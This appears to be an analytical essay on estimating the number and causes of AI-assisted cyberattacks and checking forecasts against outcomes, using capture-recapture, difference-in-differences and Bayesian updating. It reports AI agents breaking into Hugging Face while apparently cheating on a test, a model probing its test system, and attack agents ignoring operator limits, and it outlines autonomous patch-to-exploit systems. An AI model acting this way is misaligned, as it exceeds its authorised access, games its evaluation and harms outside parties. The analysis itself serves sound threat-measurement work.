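Attack counts for the most recent months are always too low, because some attacks haven't been made public yet. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 incidents in which AI agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. If attacks take equally long to be disclosed, more than half of those that began after 8 September were still unpublished on 17 November. The real delay is probably longer, because the median leaves out incidents that companies still haven't disclosed.

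Analysts can correct for this by dividing the count by the share of attacks that are usually public by that point. For example, if they know of 20 attacks from October, and 40% of attacks usually become public this quickly, they should expect a total of 50 (invented figures). *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) warns that the simple methods assume delays stay the same over time. If companies now report faster and 80% of October's attacks are already public, the total should be 25. The correction also misses attacks that are never made public.

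### Estimating from overlapping lists

Researchers can compare two lists of the same kind of attack to estimate how many attacks are missing from both. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains how biologists count animals this way. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of the second batch with tags is roughly the share of the whole population that they caught the first time.

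Suppose a security company lists 60 AI-assisted attacks in a year, a government agency separately lists 40, and 12 are on both lists (invented figures). The company found 12 of the agency's 40 attacks, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all attacks, then 60 is 30% of the total, and the total is 200. The general formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of attacks that appear on both lists. The two lists contain 88 different attacks (60 + 40 − 12), so they missed an estimated 112. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. If chance had made the overlap 8, the estimated total would be 300 instead of 200, and with an overlap of 16 it would be 150.

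The formula also assumes that all attacks are equally likely to be on a list, and that being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. Lists of cyberattacks often violate both assumptions.

One problem is that sources may copy each other. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) is an entry built from press articles about Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, so the entry and the report are not independent. In the invented example, suppose the agency adds 20 attacks that it learned about only from the company. Its list grows to 60 and the overlap to 32, so the estimated total falls from 200 to about 113. Analysts would think they knew of 78% of all attacks when they actually knew of 44%. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) describes the same bias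 in estimates of migrant deaths, where news media repeat what other sources have reported.

Even without copying, lists overlap too much if some attacks are easier to notice than others. Suppose 100 noisy attacks each have a 50% chance of getting on each list, and 100 quiet ones each have a 10% chance. Each list will contain about 60 attacks, with about 26 on both, so the estimate will be about 138 attacks instead of the true 200. In the migration study, records captured an estimated 62% to 81% of deaths but only 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, as one would expect if deadlier incidents are easier to notice.

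The estimate can also be too high. An AI company's logs and a collection of exposed servers running other companies' models cover largely different attackers, so their overlap will be small however many attacks each one records. Failing to match records of the same attack also reduces the overlap. If one list attributes an attack to Storm-0940 and the other to CovertNetwork-1658, a careless analyst will count two attacks.

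Analysts can show how much dependence matters by repeating the calculation with different assumptions. In the original example, 48 attacks are only on the company's list and 28 only on the agency's. Let θ be the odds ratio, meaning how many times higher the odds of the agency listing an attack are if the company has listed it. Then:

missed attacks = θ × 48 × 28 / 12 = 112 × θ

If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and the total is 200. If θ is 3, the lists missed 336 attacks and the total is 424. If θ is 0.5, the total is 144. Analysts can't tell from the lists which value is right, so they have to choose a plausible range from what they know about how each organisation finds its cases. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops confidence intervals for this purpose.

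The count of 57 incidents in Miessler's database with two or more independent publishers is not a valid value for m. The formula needs two complete lists, each compiled without help from the other, and that count doesn't provide them.

### Whether visibility is rising or falling

attacksurfaceai argues that visibility may decline over the next few years, especially for sophisticated attackers. Provider logs help only while attackers use hosted models, which run on a provider's computers. The newsletter expects attackers to move to models they run themselves if any of three things happens: open-weight models become about as cost-effective, safeguards on hosted models become too strict, or most attacks turn out not to need the best models. An attacker could partly make up for a weaker model by running it for longer.

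If this is right, stricter safeguards have the drawback of pushing some attackers to where no provider can watch them. Other evidence may get worse too. AI agents may get better at covering their tracks, attackers could fake the patterns that investigators use to recognise AI, and criminals may move their discussions from forums to private channels.

A shift like this could hide a large increase in attacks. Suppose 15% of attacks with hosted models become public, but only 5% of attacks with self-run models (all these figures are invented):

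| | Attacks with hosted models | Attacks with self-run models | All attacks | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 130 |
| Year 2 | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 135 |

Real attacks rise by half, while reported attacks rise by only 4%.

Other changes make attacks easier to detect. More organisations now look for AI-assisted attacks and publish what they find. Anthropic expanded its detection after studying its 832 banned accounts, so it should catch more of the same behaviour. Many attackers also use conspicuous tools such as ARTEX and Cairn, often with DeepSeek's models, so they can still be detected after moving away from American providers.

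Both trends may continue, with visibility rising for careless attackers and falling for careful ones. attacksurfaceai similarly expects more data overall but less on the most advanced attacks. Analysts should therefore estimate visibility separately for hosted and self-run models, and for more and less skilled attackers. If the number of reported sophisticated attacks stays flat, that is only weak evidence that the actual number has stayed flat too.

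### Whether AI made the difference

Before crediting AI with an attack, an analyst needs evidence that AI took part. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-driven. *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) points out that the paper cited CISA advisories, none of which mentions AI. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics couldn't tell how the researchers had established that AI was involved. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan, the business school that published the paper, withdrew it.

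Even if AI clearly took part in an attack, the attack might have happened without it. Suppose 70 of 100 AI-assisted attacks would have happened anyway (an invented figure). AI then caused the other 30, though it may have made some of the 70 faster or more damaging.

The man whose folder reached OALABS is a plausible example of an attacker who needed AI. He gave Claude a list of addresses and told it to "recon this", and Claude found exposed services, looked up known flaws and wrote the exploits. SlashGear describes him as having almost no hacking ability. But he had already broken into the server where he kept his tools, so he could do some hacking without AI, unless it helped him with that too.

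Trends across thousands of attacks are even harder to explain. Bengio and colleagues write that incident reports and threat intelligence "rarely allow for confident attribution", because a trend may come from AI or from something unrelated. They still make rough judgements by type of attack. They think AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because it can clearly do this work and several sources report its use. They think its contribution to data and credential theft was limited, even though one source found a 92.7% increase in the data stolen by ten major ransomware families. These judgements are sensible, but they establish only that AI could have contributed and that attackers used it, without estimating how many attacks it added.

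### Before and after a release

The simplest way to estimate what would have happened without a model is to extend the trend from before its release. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, did this for ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022. They fitted this equation to weekly counts:

reports = β₀ + β₁ × week + β₂ × release + β₃ × weeks since release + error

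"Release" is 0 before ChatGPT came out and 1 afterwards. β₁ is therefore the trend before the release, β₂ is the jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend after it.

The main data came from AbuseIPDB, a site where people and security systems report internet addresses involved in malicious activity. Reports jumped by 1.12 million a week (95% interval 625,000 to 1.61 million), about 24% above the level the earlier trend predicts. On Chainabuse, a site for reporting cryptocurrency scams, reports jumped by about 722 a week.

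These jumps are weak evidence that ChatGPT caused more crime. The design assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, and Luu and Samuel had no comparison series to check this. They themselves advise caution about causality. An immediate jump is also suspicious because criminals would need time to adopt a new tool, whereas a change in how people or software report addresses could take effect at once.

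Their evidence of a lasting effect on cryptocurrency scams is weaker still. In the main analysis, the weekly trend steepened by about 10 reports after the release. After they adjusted for the price of Bitcoin and the similarity between neighbouring weeks, the 95% interval for this change ran from a decrease of 10 to an increase of 37.

The design also requires a clear date when attackers could first get the model. Mythos Preview has no such date because Anthropic restricted it at first, which also makes the later rise in disclosed vulnerabilities harder to explain. If attackers adopt a model gradually, the effect will look like a slow change in the trend, which could have many other causes.

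### Affected and unaffected techniques

Analysts can deal with some of these problems by using a difference-in-differences design to compare techniques that AI should help with to techniques that it shouldn't. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) uses this design to compare courses where students could easily use AI to do their work with courses where they couldn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

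For attacks, analysts would count every recorded use of each technique, whether or not anyone suspected AI. The visibility equation would then no longer include the chance that someone recognises AI use. Comparing the two techniques' growth rates can also cancel out changes in detection and publication, provided those changes are the same for both.

In an invented example, reported uses of a technique that AI helps with triple from 40 to 120, while reported uses of a comparison technique double from 50 to 100. The ratio of the two growth factors is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5. If the share of uses that get reported doubled for both techniques, real uses of the AI-assisted technique rose by 50% and the comparison technique's stayed the same, so the ratio is still 1.5.

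This ratio measures AI's effect only if the two techniques would have grown at the same rate without AI. Analysts can check whether they grew at the same rate in earlier years, though a new law or a newly discovered flaw could still affect only one of them. Defenders who worry about AI will also look harder for the techniques they associate with it, so the share of attacks they detect may change more for one technique than for the other.

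Attackers can also switch techniques, which distorts the comparison. Suppose the affected technique and the comparison technique are each used in 100 attacks, and AI then leads 10 of the attackers using the comparison technique to switch to the affected one. The counts become 110 and 90, so the affected technique appears to have grown by 22% relative to the other, although the total number of attacks hasn't changed. Analysts should therefore check the total as well, and they should choose the comparison technique before they see the results. A good choice is a technique that is common in ordinary attacks but rare among AI users, such as manipulating a victim's cloud infrastructure.

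### Attackers with and without access

The most direct comparison is a controlled trial of uplift. If researchers assign access to AI at random, the groups should differ only by chance in skill and motivation. Bengio and colleagues describe such trials for biological weapons, in which participants work on harmless substitute tasks. Early trials found little or no effect, but they had few participants, who may not have been typical of real attackers, and better models soon made the results outdated. Trials of hacking can have the same weaknesses, and they can't show how many people will attempt an attack once a model makes it easier.

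Comparing real attackers who use AI with those who don't can overstate the uplift from AI, because nobody assigns access to AI at random and more capable attackers may have adopted it first. Suppose attackers who use AI succeed 40% of the time and others succeed 20% of the time (invented figures). The gap is 20 percentage points, but if the AI users already succeeded 35% of the time before they had AI, and the others' success rate hasn't changed, the uplift is closer to 5 points.

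Account bans could provide a better comparison. Analysts could track attackers before and after an AI company bans them, and compare them with similar attackers who keep their access. The comparison would fail if the banned attackers quickly switched to another model, and it would understate AI's effect if only some of them did. The company also can't see what attackers do after it bans them, so the evidence would have to come from victims, decoy systems or the attackers' own servers.

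## Comparing predictions with what happened

Once analysts have corrected their counts, they can compare a prediction with the outcome. If they find none of the predicted attacks, the test may have overestimated what the model could do. But attackers may also have ignored the model, safeguards or defences may have stopped them, or the attacks may have happened without anyone noticing.

### Finding the reason for a mismatch

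These explanations leave different traces:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The test misjudged the capability | The model fails under more realistic conditions, or attackers' own records show it trying and failing | Independent testers get the same result under harder conditions |
| Attackers didn't adopt the model | Few harmful requests in provider logs; attackers' servers run other models | Many recorded attempts |
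| Safeguards or defences stopped the attacks | Refusals and bans in provider logs; more break-ins where the defence was missing | Few attempts of any kind |
| The attacks happened unseen | A new kind of source turns up attacks that nobody had reported | Several independent sources that could have recorded such attacks contain none |

The most useful thing to find out is whether attackers tried. Suppose analysts predicted 30 break-ins using a new model but know of only 4 (both numbers are invented). The model's developer then searches its logs, and investigators search files that attackers left exposed.

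- If only 10 accounts asked for the relevant kind of help, few attackers adopted the model.
- If 500 asked and the model refused 450 of them, safeguards probably made the difference, unless the 450 simply went to another model.
- If most of the 500 got help but their exploits failed, either the test overstated the capability or the victims' defences worked. Investigators can separate these by running the same exploits against an undefended copy of a victim's system.
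- If the files show 40 successful break-ins that no victim reported, the attacks happened unseen.

It can be hard to rule out unseen attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Censys found exposed ARTEX consoles on 1,465 machines, and that 155 of these also ran something else Censys classes as a threat, such as a server for controlling malware. An honest security tester might run such software too, but it's reasonable to suspect there were more ARTEX campaigns than the few that companies had reported.

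Predictions can also be too low. The model may have been better than the test suggested, attackers may have adopted it quickly, safeguards may have failed, or investigators may have become better at spotting attacks. Even a prediction that comes true needs checking, because something other than AI may have caused the change.

### When a warning prevents the attack

Defenders sometimes prevent an attack by discovering it early. In May 2026, Google announced that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit on a wide scale, and Google's discovery "may have prevented that from happening". A forecast of a mass attack of this kind would have been wrong, but perhaps only because Google found the exploit in time.

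Forecasters can allow for changes in defences by making a prediction conditional. For example, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, described a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged behind or didn't change. If defenders improve their systems a lot, that forecast will be untested rather than wrong.

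Anyone whose prediction of attacks fails can claim that the warning led organisations to protect themselves. To make that claim credible, a forecaster should show that the protective measure was in place before the attacks were expected, that attackers tried anyway, and that organisations without the measure did worse.

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster expects attackers to break into 60 of 400 companies that use a faulty program, or 15%. After a public warning, 200 of the companies install a patch. Attackers break into 2 of the patched companies and 30 of the unpatched ones. The total of 32 is far below the forecast, but the rate among unpatched companies is 15%, which matches it. If the patched companies would have been broken into at the same rate without the patch, it prevented 28 break-ins. The real number is probably lower, since companies that patch quickly tend to look after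 their systems in other ways too.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared this claim with the public evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and plotted each model's score against its release date.

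Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In April it scored what the trend predicted for around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The index mostly measures exploit writing, and one of its components, ExploitBench, shows how large the jump was. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the benchmark's 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview wrote exploits that took full control of V8 for 21 of them. With the same supporting software, no other model did so for any. The models received the patch for each flaw, so they didn't have to find the flaws themselves. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked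 the results.

Based on these results, Cheng and colleagues predicted on 22 May 2026 that models as good as Mythos Preview would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, between 22 November 2026 and 22 May 2027. Epoch AI thought that if this happened, organisations would probably have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Nobody defined "widely available", so it is unclear whether a model that anyone can buy but that refuses most hacking requests would count.

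After Mythos Preview's release, disclosures of serious flaws across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Spending on finding flaws rose at the same time, so the increase isn't clear evidence that the model was better at finding them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and OpenAI had its own programme. If companies spent three times as much on searching and found as many flaws per dollar as before, disclosures would triple without any improvement in the models.

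Firefox's records make it a little easier to separate the causes. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that Firefox had about 25 security fixes a month in 2025. The monthly figure rose to about 65 in February and March 2026, when Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 model was searching with new supporting software, and to 423 in April with Mythos Preview. Wiblin concludes that both the software and the model were large factors. That seems likely, though these figures don't hold spending constant either.

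The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much less impressive. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more or better flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that earlier AI models were already very good at this work, since several AI scanners had already checked the code. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world. If almost no flaws remained, strong and weak models would both find almost none. A fairer comparison would give the old and new models the same budget and test them on the same, less thoroughly checked code.

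Sceptics made a different argument, about harm. They said that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Some of them had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good. The version that companies received in April was much better at writing exploits, but several benchmarks were too easy to show the difference.

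Wiblin lists several possible reasons why no catastrophe has happened: safeguards may be working, most break-ins may still be secret, criminals may be slow to change their habits, or Mythos Preview may be far ahead of the model that criminals could get. Most of these explanations are in the table above, and provider logs would help choose between them. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against the view that a model like GPT-5.5 would cause immediate disaster. It is little evidence about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic initially restricted access and criminals had no ordinary way to use it.

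Wiblin also withdrew his own claim that Mythos Preview could "break into almost any computer on Earth". He had reasoned that it could find serious flaws in all the major operating systems, and that groups with this ability can usually get in. But finding flaws doesn't guarantee that the model can combine enough of them to break in, and iPhones in particular are very hard targets.

Some of Anthropic's claims will be easier to check. Before the flaws were patched, it published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of them. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but once the text is published, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't been changed. Anthropic therefore can't replace a weak finding with a better one without being detected.

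The claim about exploit writing holds up. The claim about finding flaws is plausible but unproven, because nobody has separated the effect of the model's skill from the effect of the extra money. The prediction about attacks was still untested when Epoch and Wiblin wrote, since it depends on wide access.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said they were trying to cheat on the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and they used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems.

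Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argues that benchmarks had already led people to expect this capability. The evidence for this is fairly good. Models had repeatedly taken over AISI's simulated company network. Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills, had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices while working on its FrontierCyber benchmark. The test conditions also matched the breach unusually well, because safeguards were switched off in both.

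Still, the argument came after the event, and it's easy to find tests that fit a known outcome. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, another benchmark Epoch AI mentions. If the agents had tried and failed to get into Hugging Face, that score would have seemed to fit just as well. Epoch accepts that the exact details would have been hard to predict. A forecast with a date and a probability would have been much better evidence.

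The benchmarks also left out the most worrying part, which is that nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The expected number of incidents like this one depends on more than skill:

expected incidents = number of runs × chance that the agents attack an outsider unasked × chance that the attack succeeds

Capability evaluations give information about the last of these factors. Estimating the middle one requires watching what models do when they have other ways to finish a task, or none. There had been at least one warning, when AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge and the model tried to get into the system running the test, which set off a security alert. But calculating a rate would also require counting the runs in which nothing happened.

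The three incidents that Anthropic initially found in its 141,006 test runs give a rough rate of about one in 47,000 for the chance of an attack and the chance of success combined. If a developer with that rate carried out a hypothetical 100,000 runs, and the runs were independent, it would have an 88% chance of at least one incident. Behaviour that is very rare in any single run can therefore be likely to appear somewhere in a large testing programme. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three cases, with a 95% interval from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000, and another company's models and tests could be quite different.

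The benchmarks were therefore a good guide to the agents' capabilities but didn't show whether the agents would use them. None of the four explanations for a mismatch really covers this, because a forecast about criminals and spies doesn't extend to a developer's own test.

Epoch AI also expected that the best models had so far helped cybersecurity overall, because companies restricted access to them and defenders were using them to find and patch flaws. But attackers can also use patches to work out what the original flaws were, and by November 2026 Google had found an attacker using AI to do this.

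### From assisted attacks to exploit_agent

The idea that AI could exploit known flaws by itself goes back at least to 2024. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Can Autonomously Exploit 87% of One-Day Vulnerabilities* describes a test at the University of Illinois in which researchers gave an agent running on GPT-4 15 publicly known flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given their official descriptions, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. Each success cost $8.80 on average, while the researchers estimated that half an hour of a human tester's time would cost $25. Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, predicted that exploiting known flaws would probably become more automated if models became cheap enough, but he gave no date.

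The NCSC made a more specific prediction in May 2025. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", which means a probability of about 25% to 35% on its standard scale, and thought skilled people would still have to be involved. But it considered it "almost certain", meaning at least 95%, that skilled attackers would keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack, such as finding and exploiting flaws.

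On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported partial automation but no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. Help Net Security describes one case from the spring in which an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used AI to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other people's credentials in under six hours. The AI managed the scanning, fixed its own errors and kept changing the internet addresses the traffic came from.

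Ten weeks later, Google reported exploit_agent, a system it had found on an unsecured server. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* quotes Google as saying that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The table shows which stages that claim covers.

| Stage | What Google reported | Automated? |
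|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | The system compares a web application's code before and after a patch | Yes |
| Writing the exploit | It drafts code to use the flaw it has identified | Yes |
| Launching the exploit | It runs the code without asking for approval | Yes |
| Choosing victims | Data on the server suggests an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites | Not established |
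| Exploring the network, guessing passwords and keeping access | Separate scripts for these jobs were on the server | Not established |
| Stealing data | Stolen data was on the server | Not established |

NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't say how many organisations the attacker had hit, or show that one of the system's exploits had led to the data theft. The attacker could have stolen the data by hand. A comment in one file also describes the server's AI access keys as keys for an exploit_agent "pilot", which suggests a trial.

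The system worked on already patched flaws, which is easier than finding new ones. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 did well only when it had a description of the flaw. A model can use a patch to see where to look, even though a patch isn't a description. Craig Costello, a computer scientist interviewed by Information Age, aptly described a system set up to go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in". Google's analyst Kelli Vanderlee went further and said the attackers had used it to get into organisations.

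Google's announcements don't show that attackers' behaviour changed between September and November, because Google may just have found the server in that period. Others had already reported something similar. In October, Snorre Fagerland described the Cairn agents that had broken into more than 100 websites, and The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* reports that the attacker's instructions were less than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they looked for related systems and got in through a control panel. So "for the first time" should be read as the first time Google had seen it, and perhaps only for the particular route from patch to exploit.

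Other attackers steered their agents closely. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* reports that an operator for Vapor Panda, the Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX, told the agents what to do, such as finding Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software. The agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person typing. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of that rise may have come from CrowdStrike learning to recognise ARTEX.

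Kang was right about the direction, and the NCSC was right that attackers would try to automate finding and exploiting flaws. The NCSC's forecast that full automation of advanced attacks was unlikely hasn't failed yet. Exploit_agent covers only three stages of an attack, and Vapor Panda, a better example of an advanced attacker, kept a person in charge. The Cairn attacks come closest to a counterexample. Because the NCSC didn't define "advanced", someone who considers those attacks advanced could reasonably say that the forecast has already failed.

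### Zero-days, PaperCut and the NCSC's forecasts

AI could also increase the speed and number of attacks without making them fully autonomous. Tests suggest it can greatly speed up exploit writing. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws, gives models two hours per flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, a Claude model released a few months earlier. The task was easier because common protections were off, but the benchmark's creators think only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way, so the 157 are about a quarter of what was possible.

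The NCSC published two sets of forecasts, neither based on a particular test score. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. The NCSC expected the biggest gains in phishing and other deception, especially for unskilled attackers, and only limited help with writing exploits or moving through networks. In 2025, it forecast that AI would almost certainly increase attacks on unpatched systems by 2027 and shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use.

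*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These counts fit the NCSC's first forecast that AI would give attackers little help with exploits, but they would also fit if attackers didn't use AI at all. The counts include only detected zero-days, and Charrier and colleagues think attackers have become better at hiding.

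IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that Google's count of zero-day exploits rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the total was about 88, so the other seven months averaged 9.4, only slightly more than in 2025. At 9.4 a month for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be about 126, well above the range of 60 to 100 in recent years.

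It isn't clear how much of this rise comes from AI. Google's count doesn't separate exploits attackers wrote with AI from those they wrote without it. A single attack can also use several zero-days, so a few complicated attacks can sharply raise a month's count. Defenders were also using AI on a large scale to search for flaws in 2026, which may have helped them notice flaws attackers were already using.

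The August attacks on PaperCut, which makes printer management software, show how misleading the monthly count can be. *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company warned of attacks on 27 August and released patches the next day. Attackers had been combining two previously unknown flaws to take over PaperCut servers, so these flaws should be among August's 22 zero-days.

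The AI-driven campaign came afterwards. The security company GreyNoise found that an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, had set up AI agents using OpenAI's Codex software and a DeepSeek model. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA* dates the first victim to 31 August, four days after the warning. By then the flaws were public and PaperCut had released patches. The campaign therefore did not add to the zero-day count, although this is where AI was clearly involved.

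Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports that the attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a victim's server in under four hours. Two hours later, the attacker had administrator rights over a victim's whole Windows network. At the campaign's fastest, the attacker breached 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually identified 395 victims in 48 countries.

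The agents achieved less after the initial break-in. They collected credentials from 280 victims but took control of the whole network at only 12, or 3%. According to Clubic, the attacker still set the goals and decided what to do with each victim. This slowed the operation, as the agents left some networks untouched for days when no instructions came. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, install ransomware or sell the access.

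The agents also ignored some of their instructions. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, most in the former Soviet region, but GreyNoise found victims in several of these countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan. Tests of what the agents could do would not have predicted this, as was also the case at Hugging Face.

AI was not the only reason for the damage. Huntress, another security company, tracks about 2,500 PaperCut installations, and 47% of them were running versions so old that no patch was available at the end of August. An ordinary script can also send one exploit to many servers within seconds. The AI seems to have saved the work of building the exploit, testing it and adapting to each network. This fits DeepMind's judgement in 2025 that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them reach more targets.

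The NCSC's forecasts come out of this unevenly:

| Forecast | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| To 2025: AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks | No agreed count or baseline | Impossible to score |
| To 2025: more advanced uses of AI are unlikely before 2025 | The first documented large AI-run campaign, by GTG-1002, took place in September 2025 | Correct, on public evidence |
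| To 2025: the most capable states get minimal help with moving through networks | GTG-1002 used Claude for this | Doubtful, but nobody measured the uplift |
| To 2027: AI will almost certainly increase attacks on unpatched systems | The PaperCut campaign; exploit_agent | Supported, but the size of the increase is unknown |
| To 2027: AI will almost certainly shorten the time from disclosure to exploitation | Four days in the PaperCut campaign | Open |

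The NCSC did name an indicator for its first set of forecasts, writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. This is a poor indicator because, by that standard, the 22 zero-days in August would be evidence of effective AI use even if no attacker had used AI to find any of them.

The forecast about speed is still open because PaperCut is a single case and doesn't clearly support it. The NCSC had already written in May 2025 that the gap between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, so a four-day gap doesn't show that it has shrunk further. The four-hour figure measures how long the attacker worked before the first success, and the attacker may have spent the previous three days on something else. To settle the question, analysts would need the median gap for many flaws in 2025 and again in 2027, with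 flaws that attackers used before disclosure counted separately. They would also need to know which attackers used AI.

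## Updating the estimates

Analysts can revise a forecast before it can be settled. Both a new report and a long period without one are reasons to change an estimate. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change from the prior, which is the analysts' probability before the new evidence, to the posterior, which is their probability after it.

### Learning from silence

Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that attackers are using a new AI capability and, if they are, a 30% chance of a public report within six months (both figures are invented). Six months pass without a report.

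In 200 situations like this one, attackers would be using the capability in 100. Somebody would report it in 30 of those, leaving 70 without a report. The other 100 would also have no report, because nobody would be using the capability. Attackers would therefore be using it in 70 of the 170 situations without a report, so the posterior is 41%.

If the chance of a report had been 90%, only 10 of the first 100 situations would have no report. The posterior would then be 10/110, or 9%. In general, if *p* is the prior and *r* is the chance that use would have led to a report:

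probability of use after silence = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)]

A lack of reports is therefore good evidence against conspicuous activity, such as mass attacks with a tool that leaves control panels open to the internet, but almost no evidence against spying by careful groups that run their own models. If such spying had a 5% chance of being reported within six months, six months without a report would lower the probability that it is happening only from 50% to 49%.

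Analysts should choose *r* before the six months begin, because afterwards anyone who believes in the threat can claim that a report was never likely. They should also allow for delays in publication. A month without reports after a model's release shows very little if attacks usually take more than two months to become public.

Longer periods without reports also need careful interpretation. If each half-year independently had a 30% chance of producing a report, five half-years without one would lower the probability from 50% to 14%. But the analysts may not know how visible the attacks are. If they think the chance of a report per half-year is equally likely to be 5% or 55%, the average is still 30%, but five half-years without a report would lower the probability only to 28%, because the lack of reports is also evidence that any attacks are hard to see.

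### Revising a rate

Analysts often want to know how many attacks of a certain kind occur, not just whether any do. Suppose they expect about 2 a month but are quite unsure. They can express this with a Gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown rate because it rules out negative values and is easy to update. Its two parameters are shape and rate, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. A Gamma prior with shape 2 and rate 1 has a mean of 2 attacks a month, and it carries as much weight as one month of perfect observation in which the analysts saw 2 attacks.

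Over the next six months, they find reports of 3 attacks. They think visibility is 20%, meaning that one attack in five becomes public (again, all the inputs are invented). They update the prior as follows:

1. Six months at 20% visibility are worth 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 months of perfect observation.
2. The 3 reported attacks raise the shape from 2 to 5.
3. The 1.2 months raise the rate parameter from 1 to 2.2.
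4. The posterior mean is 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3 attacks a month.

If visibility is 80%, the same six months count as 4.8 months of perfect observation, so the posterior mean is 5 / 5.8, or 0.86 attacks a month.

So the same three reports raise the estimate if visibility is 20% and more than halve it if visibility is 80%. At 2 attacks a month, the analysts expected 12 attacks in six months. With 20% visibility, they should have seen about 2.4 of them, slightly fewer than the 3 reported. With 80% visibility, they should have seen about 9.6, far more than 3.

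The assumed visibility matters much more here than one report more or less:

| Reports in six months | Attacks a month, 20% visibility | Attacks a month, 80% visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.86 |
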